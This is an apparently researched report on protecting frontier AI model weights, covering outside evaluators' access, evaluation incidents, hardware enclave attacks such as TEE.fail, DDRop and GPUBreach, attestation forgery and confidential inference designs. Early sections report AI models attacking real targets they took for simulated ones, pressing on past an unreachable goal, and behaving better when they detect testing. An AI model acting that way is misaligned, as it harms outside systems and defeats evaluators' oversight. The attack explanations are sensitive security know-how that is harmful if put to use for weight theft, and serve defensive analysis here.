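Instructing a model not to use the internet, rather than telling it that it has no access, is a small but sensible change. A model that has been told it has no access may take a real website for part of the simulation. The instruction not to use the internet still applies if someone has connected the machine by mistake.

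The requirement that an exercise have a solution also comes from experience. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable, and a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it from ending the exercise. Muncaster reports that it tried to give up seven more times before it looked elsewhere. AISI also found that faulty instructions had led some of its agents to conclude wrongly that they couldn't solve the challenge within the rules.

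Irregular disabled the affected test, expanded its manual reviews and set up a team to challenge its assumptions. It also plans to agree more clearly with customers on the details of each test, and to keep checking that invented names don't match real ones. AISI is adding live monitoring and will require a reason each time someone wants to turn on internet access. OpenAI promised to review how it approves risky outside tests.

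Most of these measures protect other companies from the model under test, but some also help protect the developer. An environment that can reach only the API gives an intruder at the evaluator fewer ways in and out, and keys kept outside that environment are harder for an agent or a thief to find. But none of these measures would have prevented the theft of METR's key, which was on a researcher's private server outside METR's managed systems.

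### The case for deeper access

A developer might reasonably want to give evaluators less access after such failures, but tests based on answers alone are becoming less reliable. Some models can detect when they are being tested and may then behave better. Meta reports that Apollo Research found a higher rate of such awareness in Muse Spark than in any model Apollo had previously tested. An evaluator who sees only good behaviour from such a model can't easily tell whether it would behave the same way in ordinary use.

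Anthropic's investigation of its own incidents shows what closer access can reveal. In July the company said that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated, which matched Claude's stated reasoning. By September the company had revised that explanation. Its researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Making the situation look more real hardly changed what the model did, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the earlier conversation, were much more likely to recognise a real system. The researchers concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards carrying on.

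They also examined the model's internal calculations, but found only weak evidence that its statements differed from its internal state. The more informative experiments required access to the model's hidden reasoning and the ability to restart a run from a chosen point. A developer can offer both without handing over the weights. An evaluator that needs to do more than query the model therefore doesn't always need the deepest access, and the developer can ask which experiment each extra permission is for.

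European rules encourage more openness with outside evaluators. The EU's code of practice gives examples of adequate access, including access to a model's internal calculations, its hidden reasoning and versions with the fewest safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The code also requires evaluators to follow strict security and confidentiality rules.

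A developer that exports every number a model computes internally may in effect be giving away the weights. In much of a model, a layer multiplies a list of numbers *x* by a grid of weights *W* to produce a new list *y* = *Wx*. Someone who sees enough pairs of *x* and *y* can solve for *W*. If *x* contains 16,000 numbers, 16,000 sufficiently different pairs are enough in principle, and running the model on a long article can produce that many. Rounding errors and the steps between layers make this harder in practice.

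### Testing on the developer's own machines

A developer can reduce this risk by having the evaluator run experiments at its office or in a closed workspace that the evaluator logs in to, and take away only the results. This already happens in investigations. Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI's premises, over three visits, to study the Hugging Face incident. They found about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, as Semafor reported.

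Most of the analysis has to happen inside the workspace, because a model's internal calculations take up so much space. A model with 100 layers, each producing 16,000 two-byte numbers per token, would generate 3.2 megabytes per token, or 3.2 gigabytes for a text of 1,000 tokens. RAND's suggested limit of 1 gigabyte of results per person a month would cover the raw data for only about 300 tokens. A finding such as "this pattern appears in 12% of the dishonest answers" takes up a few bytes, and someone at the developer can read it before it leaves the workspace.

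Evaluators lose some independence in this arrangement. The developer can see their tests and might train the next model to pass them. It also controls which version of the model they examine and can slow their work by withholding tools or permissions. Evaluators can hold back some tests to run later through the API, and the contract can guarantee their right to publish. In its agreement with METR, Anthropic allows employees to share confidential information and says it will give the investigators as much time as they need.

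Testing inside the developer's network can also put a dangerous agent nearer to the weights. An agent that escapes from a workspace there may find the developer's own storage and credentials, whereas a leak from an evaluator's server may affect only that server and whatever it can reach on the internet. The test machines therefore need to be separate from the rest of the network, as Anthropic says its own were, and the service that runs the model should accept only queries from them.

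Most tests of what a model can do require only queries to the developer's API from a sealed environment. Experiments on the model's internal calculations are better done in the developer's workspace. Putting a copy of the weights on the evaluator's machines is hard to justify unless the evaluator can protect it at least as well as the developer can, and few evaluators could. A government laboratory with a classified network might be an exception.

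### What an empty record can prove

None of the evaluator incidents of 2026 involved a reported theft of weights, and no theft of weights from a cloud host has become public. The record is too short to conclude that such thefts are very rare.

Suppose, for illustration, that twelve hosts have each held frontier weights for five years, which makes 60 host-years without a known theft. If thefts occur independently at a constant average rate of *r* per host-year, the chance of seeing none is e^(−60*r*), which falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.05. The clean record therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 5% per host per year. If people notice only half of all thefts, that limit doubles to about 10%.

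The table shows how likely a clean record would be at different true rates.

| True yearly rate per host | Every theft noticed | Half of thefts noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% | 97% |
| 1% | 55% | 74% |
| 5% | 5% | 22% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 5% |

A clean record is therefore likely whether the yearly rate of theft per host is 0.1% or 1%. But with twelve hosts, a rate of 0.1% means about a 1% chance of at least one theft a year, while a rate of 5% means about a 45% chance.

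The assumption that half of thefts would come to light may be too high. METR didn't notice the use of its key for three weeks. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident in its own transcripts, and the first two organisations it reached about the other attacks hadn't noticed them. A theft of weights would be easier to spot because it would move far more data than most of these incidents did, but the thief would also be trying to hide it.

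The known leaks are a biased sample. The public learned of the LLaMA and Mistral leaks because the leakers shared the models openly, whereas a spy or a rival would keep a stolen model private.

Past years are also a poor guide to future ones because frontier weights are worth more than they were in 2023, more hosts hold them, and AI models can now help attackers find software flaws. Even if the theft rate stayed constant and every theft were noticed, it would take about 3,000 host-years without a theft, or 250 years with twelve hosts, to bring the 95% upper limit on the annual rate per host down to 0.1%.

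## Laboratory attacks by someone who holds the machine

Researchers can test whether a host could copy model weights by attacking their own server as a dishonest host would, which is faster than waiting for thefts to become public. Such an experiment shows whether a protection holds against an attacker with a certain kind of access, but it does not measure how many such attackers exist or how often they try. A successful attack is more informative than a failed one, because a single success disproves a claim of security, while researchers may fail only because they missed something.

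The host of an ordinary rented machine can normally read its memory through the hypervisor, so it needs no special attack. Laboratory attacks matter for servers with confidential computing, which run the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of the processor that should keep code and data unreadable to the machine's operator. These servers also provide attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which code is running. The developer can check this statement before releasing the key to the weights.

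### Encryption that repeats itself

Intel and AMD make the main TEEs for server processors. Intel's SGX isolates a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine. All three encrypt data before it leaves the processor for the memory modules, so anyone who taps the connection sees only encrypted data, or ciphertext.

The weakness is that this encryption is deterministic. *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the calculation as *c* = *P*(*v* ⊕ *m*) ⊕ *m*. Here *c* is the ciphertext, *v* is the value that the program stores, *P* is the encryption function, *m* is a mask that depends only on the address, and ⊕ is a simple way of combining two strings of bits. *P* and the mask for a given address stay the same from one write to the next, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext.

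Suppose a program repeatedly stores either "yes" or "no" at one address, and an observer sees the ciphertexts A, A, B, A. The observer can't decrypt them, but knows that the first, second and fourth values are the same. If the observer learns that A stands for "yes", they can read the whole sequence. Cryptographic programs are vulnerable to this because they often pick values from a short list, and the secret key determines which ones they pick.

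Model weights are much harder to read this way. The encryption works on 16-byte blocks, each holding eight two-byte weights. Those eight weights can take 2¹²⁸ combinations of values, too many for anyone to compile into a dictionary.

Mixing a counter into the encryption, so that every write looks different, would remove the weakness, but the processor would have to store and check the counters. An older version of SGX for personal computers had stronger encryption but supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory. Intel weakened the encryption to raise the limit to 1 terabyte.

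### TEE.fail

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix reported an attack on this weakness. They presented their paper, *TEE.fail*, at a security conference in 2026. They assumed an attacker with physical access to the server and control of its operating system. They placed an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and a memory module and recorded the encrypted traffic.

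Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000 on equipment, much of it second-hand. They compare this with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 from Lee, Jung and colleagues' *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, a 2020 experiment in which researchers learned about a program by watching which memory addresses it used. Even RAND's weakest class of attacker has a budget of $1,000, so the price of parts no longer rules out any class. Lack of expertise still rules out some attackers, although Chuang and colleagues argue that hobbyists could carry out the attack.

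The team tested Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5 processors. On Intel, they recovered the key that underlies attestation for both SGX and TDX from a machine that had passed Intel's own checks as fully up to date. On AMD, they recovered a key that OpenSSL, a widely used software library, was using to sign data inside a protected virtual machine. AMD's Ciphertext Hiding feature was switched on, but it only stops the hypervisor from reading the encrypted memory and doesn't stop a device attached to the memory wires from doing so.

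The researchers also attacked services in use, including a blockchain network called Secret. Every server on that network held the same master key, so breaking into one server's protected memory was enough to obtain it. A developer that gives all its servers one key to the weights would have the same problem.

No frontier model was stolen in the experiment, and in October 2025 The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used the method outside a laboratory.

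### From a stolen key to the weights

An attestation key is valuable because its signature is the developer's only proof that a remote machine is protected. Suppose a developer stores encrypted weights with a host and releases the decryption key only to servers that pass attestation. A host that has stolen an attestation key can start an unprotected server, write a report describing it as a protected one running the developer's software, and sign the report with the stolen key. The signature is valid, so the developer's key management system releases the decryption key. The host can then decrypt an exact copy of the weights without reading any of them from protected memory.

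Nvidia's GPU protection can fail in the same way because it relies partly on the processor beside the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which the developer checks one statement from Intel's TDX and another from the GPU. The paper concludes that the weights are then protected in the processor, in GPU memory and on the links between GPUs.

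Chuang and colleagues forged the Intel statement and passed off a genuine GPU statement from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, then passed Nvidia's check while running without any protection. The team didn't have to break the GPU's own defences. No one has published a way to do so, but that is only mildly reassuring, because the study *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes Nvidia's system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

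The stolen key can sign false reports for any processor, so it doesn't need to come from one of the host's servers. If a developer accepts every genuine Intel machine, a thief could extract a key at home from a second-hand server. The thief would still need the encrypted weights and a way to pose as one of the developer's servers.

Chuang and colleagues recommend a list of approved processors, which would block that thief. The list would protect less against the host, which would need a key from only one of the processors on it. If the roughly 325,000 GPUs that SpaceX listed in its June prospectus are installed eight to a server, the list would have about 40,000 entries.

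Attestation can also fail without a stolen key. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker can divert a connection so that the customer checks a genuine protected server but encrypts data for a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Affected products include the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

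### Recording memory and changing it

TEE.fail is one of four related interposer attacks from 2025 and 2026. They differ mainly in whether they record memory traffic or interfere with it, and whether they work on DDR4 memory or its successor, DDR5, which newer servers use.

| Attack | Memory | What the device does | Target | Cost of parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Records encrypted data | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 |
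| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Redirects reads and writes | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Records encrypted data | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Discards writes | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | $159 |

WireTap came from much the same team as TEE.fail and recovered an SGX attestation key, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The WireTap researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that their attack mainly breaches confidentiality, while Battering RAM mainly breaches integrity, the assurance that nobody has altered the data. Battering RAM let its users read memory that SGX protects and broke AMD's attestation on fully patched systems, SecurityWeek reported. KU Leuven, the Belgian university behind Battering RAM, noted that the underlying hardware remained exposed even though Intel and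 AMD had issued software fixes for a related 2024 attack.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed that an interposer can alter data on DDR5 servers. These servers had seemed safe from such devices for a year, because DDR5's command format defeated Battering RAM's method. The new interposer drops selected writes, so the processor later reads old data as if it were current. The encryption doesn't reveal the change, because the old ciphertext still decrypts correctly.

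This attack is more practical than TEE.fail in some respects. Installing the device takes minutes, and everything afterwards happens in software. The memory also runs at its normal speed, while TEE.fail required a slowdown that the machine's user might notice. The $159 figure excludes research and assembly labour, but the team has published its designs, so a later attacker would avoid much of the research.

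On Intel TDX, the researchers switched a protected virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in readable form and then restored the original data. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working, so at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that this worked only in TDX's default mode. Even in the stronger optional mode, though, the researchers could start their own virtual machine and make it pass attestation as someone else's trusted software. That would be enough to steal weights, because the developer would send the key to that virtual machine.

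The attack also undercuts an assumption behind Nvidia's protection. In August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* listed hardware detection of replayed memory as one of the properties it relied on. A month later, DDRop showed that Intel's processors can accept old data without warning.

### The chip makers' reply

Intel and AMD don't dispute the findings, but both say they don't promise protection against such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. In its response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) said that its memory encryption offers "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities", and that it had published this limit in 2021. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025)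 leaves that position unchanged. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that it can't fix the encryption in existing processors with an update.

The exclusion is reasonable if the customer trusts the host to guard its building. A TEE can still protect the weights from outsiders who hack the host's software and from administrators who work remotely. These people far outnumber the technicians who touch the machines at a large cloud company, so the protection is worth having.

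The limits that Intel and AMD set are much less reasonable if the customer distrusts the host itself, because a customer using their processors still has to trust whoever controls physical access to the machine. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes TEEs as a way to separate whoever runs a chip from whoever secures it, so that a cloud provider can't see what its customer computes. VentureBeat writes that Nvidia's latest rack system, Vera Rubin, encrypts every link among its 72 GPUs and 36 processors and lets customers verify security cryptographically instead of relying on contracts with cloud providers.

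Intel and AMD's security promises for confidential computing assume that someone keeps physical attackers away from the servers. If the servers at Colossus use these companies' processors with confidential computing, Anthropic's arrangement with SpaceX leaves SpaceX, a competitor, responsible for doing so. The promises depend in the same way on whoever controls a data centre abroad. De Meulemeester and colleagues list government-compelled access, dishonest staff and tampering during delivery among the ways an attacker could reach a server.

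Intel advises customers to find out how well a platform is physically protected, and suggests that, during attestation, owners identify the machines they control. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check that a server is in a known cloud data centre. This stops a stranger from using a key taken from a server in a garage, but it doesn't stop a technician who works in the data centre, or the host, because the host confirms where the machine is.

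The four interposer attacks show that a developer can't count a server TEE as tamper-resistant hardware, so RAND's advice to combine confidential computing with other independent layers of protection at SL4 looks well founded. RAND's experts gave a crime syndicate at most a 20% chance of breaking into tamper-resistant hardware. The attacks don't disprove that estimate, because the makers of server TEEs never claimed that their products resist someone with physical access.

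### Attacks aimed at the weights themselves

A thief who defeats attestation gets the whole weights file. Other researchers have tried to work out the weights from signals that leak while a protected model runs. This approach is slower but doesn't require the developer to hand over a key.

HyperTheft, published in 2024, assumes a malicious host that watches which encrypted memory writes repeat. The weights are already in memory before the model starts, so the repetitions come from its intermediate results and give only partial, indirect information about the weights. Yuan and colleagues therefore trained a second neural network to turn a record of the repetitions into a new set of weights that would do the same job, rather than trying to recover the exact originals.

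The researchers produced more than 8,000 such sets, which were right 77–97% of the time on tests such as telling two handwritten digits apart. The attacker needed a record of only one run and never had to query the model. However, the models were tiny by current standards, and no task involved more than ten categories. For the smaller networks, the researchers simulated the leak instead of recording it from an AMD processor, and for a larger image model they recovered only some layers. They also considered it impractical at the time to put very large models inside a TEE.

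Later work used different signals. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) recovers weights from a network inside SGX by following its memory access patterns. The attacker needs control of the server's software but no hardware device. *Kraken* (2026) measures a GPU's electromagnetic radiation and includes a proof of concept in which a language model's weights influence a signal picked up from a distance. It notes that if a company has fine-tuned a public model, a thief may need only a small part of the weights. That makes customized open models a more realistic target than a frontier model with trillions of secret weights.

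Some designs save time by putting only part of a language model in a TEE and scrambling the data sent to the unprotected part. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, found a weakness in a common version that reuses secret values calculated in advance. As in the memory attacks, reuse makes encryption faster but gives an observer something to compare.

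No published experiment of this kind has recovered a frontier model. A host with physical access would do better to forge an attestation, which would give it an exact copy of all the weights.

### Attacks by another customer

A customer of the same cloud company has no physical access to the machine but may be able to run programs on the same GPU. Several 2026 attacks rely on this kind of access and use Rowhammer, a technique in which a program reads one row of memory cells so rapidly that bits flip in the row beside it.

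In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) flipped bits to change a GPU's record of which memory belongs to which program. An ordinary user's program could then read and alter all of the GPU's memory, and the researchers used this access to obtain another program's language-model weights. They then took control of the whole computer. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) describes two similar attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, which also progress from the GPU to the host machine.

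The GPUBreach experiment used an RTX A6000, a workstation card that some cloud companies rent out, with error correction switched off. Error correction repairs flipped bits but can slow the card by up to 10%. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that left it off by default. The researchers reported their findings to Nvidia in November 2025 and later to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Nvidia replied that it might update its security notice, and Google paid them a $600 reward.

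Nvidia's standard advice against Rowhammer was to switch on error correction (Amir, 2026, *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*). In August 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto bypassed this protection with an attack called GPUThor. *엔비디아 워크스테이션 GPU, ECC 뚫려 루트 권한까지…GPUThor 공격 공개* (송, 2026) reports that the researchers cut the time needed to take full control from 21.9 hours to 1.1 minutes.

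These attacks are a limited threat to frontier weights at present. They work on graphics cards with GDDR6 memory, while the server GPUs that run frontier models use high-bandwidth memory, on which Lin and colleagues knew of no demonstrated Rowhammer attack. However, Nvidia's notice suggests that several generations of its GPUs may be affected, including the server generations Hopper and Blackwell. Developers also tend to rent whole servers, so they don't share the machine with other customers.

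Renting the whole server doesn't remove the risk entirely. GPUBreach let a program with ordinary permissions take over a machine that nobody else was using. A malicious software library, like the LiteLLM releases of March 2026, could try the same attack with the same permissions if it ran on a vulnerable GPU.

Server GPUs also have weaknesses, though the published ones reveal less. Nvidia lets a host divide a GPU into isolated partitions for different customers. *PAGE404* (2026) shows that on Nvidia's GH200, which combines a processor with a GPU, one customer can infer what kind of work another is running in a separate partition. This reveals business data but not the weights.

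### Which partners could carry out these attacks

The table compares the access that each experiment assumed with the access that partners normally have.

| Experiment | What the attacker needed | What it recovered | Partner in a position to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the operating system | Intel attestation key; a signing key on AMD | Host staff |
| WireTap | Physical access and control of the server's software | Intel SGX attestation key | Host staff |
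| Battering RAM | Brief physical access and control of the server's software | Readable SGX memory; false AMD attestation | Host staff; repair technicians or memory suppliers with inside help |
| DDRop | One short visit and control of the server's software | Readable TDX memory in default mode; false TDX attestation | Host staff; repair technicians or suppliers with inside help |
| HyperTheft | A view of encrypted memory writes | Working substitutes for small models | Host staff |
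| GPUBreach | A program on the same GPU, error correction off | Other programs' memory, including weights; control of the machine | Another customer |
| GPUThor | A program on the same GPU | Control of the machine | Another customer |
| PAGE404 | A partition of the same GPU | The kind of work another customer runs | Another customer |

The interposer attacks all require physical access to the machine and control of its software. At a large cloud company, different people usually have these. A repair technician can open a server but may have no login, and an administrator may never enter the building. A spy would usually have to recruit both. A supplier who ships altered memory modules also needs someone to control the software later.

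This separation doesn't restrain the host's managers, who can assign both jobs. It is also weaker at a small or new host, where the same few people may both repair and administer the servers.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) uses only software to extract the secret from which AMD's older EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. An administrator therefore wouldn't need a technician to visit the machine, and the processor makers' exclusion of physical attacks doesn't cover this case.

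## Running a model on a host that cannot read its weights

Confidential inference means serving a finished model from inside a TEE, so that the host supplies the machine but can't read the weights. The June 2025 paper *Confidential Inference Systems*, by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, describes how to build such a service. Laboratory attacks have broken server TEEs, so a developer also needs protections that don't depend on the chip, such as limits on outgoing data and control over who enters the server hall.

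### From an encrypted file to a running model

The developer encrypts the weights before they leave its own systems, so the host can keep the file in ordinary cloud storage. On the server, the host's software starts a TEE and passes messages in and out of it. Inside the TEE, a program called a loader decrypts the weights and runs the model. It gets the key in five steps:

1. The loader creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can lock data with the public key, but only the private key, which stays inside the TEE, can unlock it.
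2. The hardware signs an attestation that contains the temporary public key and a fingerprint of the loader's code.
3. The loader sends the attestation to the key management system.
4. The key management system checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of approved loaders.
5. If everything matches, the key management system locks the key to the weights with the temporary public key and sends it back.

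The host carries every message in this exchange but can't use the key, because it doesn't have the temporary private key. The TEE also switches off debugging tools that would let the host watch the loader run. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a loader in debug mode can get the key, an attacker can probably decrypt the weights outside the TEE.

Confidential inference protects only the running copy. An unencrypted backup, or a copy left over from training, is as easy to steal as before. For the most dangerous models, the two companies suggest destroying the unencrypted weights once the encrypted version is ready, or training the model inside a TEE from the start.

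### Two ways to include the GPU

The GPU does most of the calculations, so a TEE on the main processor alone doesn't protect the weights. Some GPUs have their own TEE. Such a GPU can fetch the key itself, while the main processor passes along data it can't read. Alternatively, a TEE on the main processor can decrypt the weights and re-encrypt them for the GPU.

Nvidia's recent GPUs use a trusted execution environment (TEE) on each chip. According to Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*, hardware firewalls keep the host's operating system and administrators out of a protected region of GPU memory. The weights are unencrypted inside that region. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) explains that encryption covers the CPU's memory and the link to the GPU. The Blackwell generation also encrypts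 the links between GPUs, but the older Hopper generation doesn't. While a model is running, those links mostly carry partial results rather than weights.

If the GPU has no TEE, the system can attach it to the processor's TEE and block all other software from using the GPU. Hardware can enforce this, or the developer can treat a whole virtual machine as the TEE, which adds an operating system that may have flaws. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this approach isn't fully secure, because the weights travel to the GPU unencrypted.

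Anthropic has had to consider this weaker approach because not all of its chips fully support confidential computing. Its post *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, published with the paper, describes a small loader that runs in its own virtual machine, separate from most of the software that serves Claude. The loader accepts only programs that Anthropic's build system has signed after several engineers have reviewed the code. An intruder who took over the rest of the serving software could send requests to the model but couldn't read its weights.

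The host could still read the weights, because its hypervisor separates the loader from everything else. Anthropic says it will rely on its hosts to secure the hypervisor and the building until better hardware support arrives. The company called this work early research in 2025, and in February 2026 it put other security projects ahead of a wider study of confidential computing.

### Where to keep the key

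Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key management system. The most convenient is the host's own cloud, which may already be able to check attestations from its TEEs. But an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account at Amazon, for example, could find the encrypted weights in storage and see which key protects them. The attacker could then edit the key's policy to give the account permission to decrypt, and read the weights without compromising the TEE.

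| Location of the key management system | Stolen cloud administrator account | Dishonest host | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's cloud | Can change the rules and decrypt | Can bypass the rules | Little extra work, but weak protection |
| Developer's own machine | Can't change the rules | Doesn't control the keys | Securing the machine and checking attestations correctly |
| Inside a TEE at the host | Can't change the rules | Can't read the keys unless it breaks the TEE | Keeping the keys when the TEE restarts |

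The developer could keep its machine in its own building or at another cloud company, but not at the host that runs the model, because the host could then reach the keys again. An intruder at the developer could still change the rules, so the developer would be wise to require two people to approve each change.

Keeping the key in the TEE from the moment it is created comes closest to what RAND asks for at SL4 and SL5. But some TEEs have no permanent storage, so they would lose the key in a power cut. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using a TEE that is always on, but this makes the system more complicated.

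A forged attestation defeats all three arrangements, because the key management system would accept it wherever that system ran. Moving the keys away from the host protects against a stolen cloud account or a dishonest key administrator at the host, but not against a thief who has broken the TEE.

### Why both sides check the loader

Attestation shows which code is running, but not whether the code is safe. A function hidden in the loader could send out the readable weights it handles. The loader also handles customers' prompts, which the host has promised to protect. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want both the developer and the host to be able to read the loader's source code, which contains no secrets. The same loader can run many models, so the companies don't have to repeat the whole review for each release.

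Whoever turns the source into a working program could add something that reading the source wouldn't reveal. The best remedy is a reproducible build, in which both companies compile the same source and get identical files. If the files differ, someone has changed the code or the tools. Where a reproducible build isn't possible, specialists can compare the finished program with its source, or an independent organisation can build it.

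The loader also includes third-party software. If a malicious library like the LiteLLM releases of March 2026 got into an approved loader, the loader would still pass attestation, because its fingerprint would match the approved one. An attacker could also tamper with the tools that build the loader. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 demonstration in which tools for building SGX programs came over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

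The fingerprint also has to cover everything that affects how the loader behaves. If it leaves out a setting, an attacker can change that setting and still pass attestation. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system in which the security company Trail of Bits stressed gaps of this kind.

When engineers find a flaw in a loader, the developer has to remove that version's fingerprint from the approved list. Otherwise an attacker could start the old version, let it obtain the key and then exploit the flaw.

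### Nvidia's design for customers' own machines

Nvidia published a reference design, last updated on 1 June 2026, for developers who want to install proprietary models on customers' machines. According to Nvidia's *Introduction*, the usual choices protect either the weights, through an online service, or the customer's data, through open weights that the customer can run in-house. The design is meant to protect both, and it follows the same steps as the Pattern Labs and Anthropic paper.

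Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* sets out what each party does and what it can't reach. The main roles are:

| Party | Trusted to | Kept away from |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Approve the software and set the rules for releasing keys | The customer's infrastructure, stored data and logs |
| Customer | Decide what data goes in and what the system may log | Readable weights and their keys |
| Operator of the machines | Start the system correctly and keep it running | Readable weights, keys and the TEE's memory |
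| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | Make the TEE software and its checks work | Keys, unless it also runs the key service |
| Key-release authority | Apply the rules and record each release | The machines, by default |

The design protects against an administrator who tries to read the TEE's memory, a thief who looks for readable weights on a disk, and anyone who attaches ordinary debugging tools. Nvidia explicitly excludes side channels, physical attacks, flaws in the developer's own software, and a compromised administrator of the attestation or key service. The design also cannot stop the operator from turning the machine off.

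Nvidia's design doesn't cover physical attacks, which is a bigger problem on a customer's premises than at a large cloud company. A customer that wanted the weights could try a memory attack at leisure, because it owns the room and its own administrators could help. The design protects a developer well from an honest customer with a careless administrator, but much less from a customer determined to copy the model.

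Nvidia is also less strict about checking the software. It says the parties can usually agree on signed programs, permitted network connections and logging rules without reading each other's source code, though sensitive deployments may need a full review.

Nvidia's *Reference Implementations* describes a version in which the security company Fortanix supplies the systems that check attestations and hold the keys, while the developer sets the rules for releasing the keys. Fortanix can run these systems as an online service, which makes it another partner whose staff affect the security of the weights. Nvidia validated this version on servers that each have eight workstation-class GPUs and about 760 gibibytes of GPU memory in total. A 2-terabyte model wouldn't fit on one of these servers, but the design also supports Nvidia's larger server GPUs.

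The developer also has to trust the chip makers. Gloria Z points out that whoever controls a manufacturer's attestation keys, or can certify new ones, could in principle sign valid reports without having the chip. A developer that distrusts its host may prefer to trust the chip maker instead, but a government that can pressure the chip maker would gain a way to get at the weights.

### Products on sale and confirmed use

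A developer can now rent protected servers from several clouds. Jiemian News's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务* (2026) reports that Nvidia launched Confidential Bare Metal on 21 October 2026, which lets frontier developers run their own software on whole servers in other companies' data centres. Nvidia says this keeps the infrastructure provider "outside the trusted boundary", but it doesn't change who can open the server. Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale all support Nvidia's confidential computing in some form. Jiemian News's list doesn't include Amazon or SpaceX.

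Support from a cloud doesn't mean that a developer has switched the protection on. The public evidence of actual use is mostly about customers' premises:

- **Google:** In April 2026 Google Cloud began a preview of its Gemini Flash models on Blackwell GPUs for connected customers of Google Distributed Cloud, having already supported isolated sites. It quotes a customer that has deployed Gemini for manufacturing. Google had said in 2025 that the product would use confidential computing, but the quotation doesn't confirm that this customer's system does.
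- **Google and Cirrascale:** Driggers of the cloud company Cirrascale describes a separate arrangement in *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*. The complete model runs on hardware that belongs to Cirrascale or the customer, with confidential computing to guard it.
- **SpaceXAI:** Nvidia says that SpaceXAI and Dell use its technology to protect model weights on business customers' premises, but it doesn't give the number of sites.
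- **Cohere:** Cohere sells a service called Model Vault Encrypted, which runs its models in TEEs on both the processor and the GPU. Cohere plans to add Confidential Bare Metal.

As far as public statements show, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI uses confidential inference to serve its main models. The best evidence of it therefore comes from places other than the large cloud sites that hold most copies of frontier weights. SpaceXAI protects its own weights from its customers, but nothing published shows whether Anthropic's weights have the same protection at SpaceX's data centres.

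Many private AI services use TEEs to keep users' messages from the company running the service, including the systems from Apple, WhatsApp and Google that Gloria Z describes. A TEE built for that purpose may also hide the weights from a host, but only if the developer controls the key and checks the loader for ways the weights could be stolen.

The variety of AI chips makes it harder to use confidential computing widely. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, lists Google's TPUs among the chips that don't yet support it, but Gloria Z reports that Google's design for private AI includes protected TPUs. Google may have the feature for its own services without offering it to cloud customers. Anthropic uses TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as well as GPUs, so Nvidia's products can protect only part of its fleet.

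### The cost in speed

Published measurements of the slowdown range from about 1% to more than 100%, mainly because they cover different software and workloads.

| Source | Hardware | Effect of confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | B300 | 1.0–7.5% less text per second |
| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | B200 | 1–3% less with well-configured software, 30–40% less with standard software |
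| Verma and Drean | B300 and H200 | About 1% more delay per token with adapted software, 30% to over 100% with standard software |

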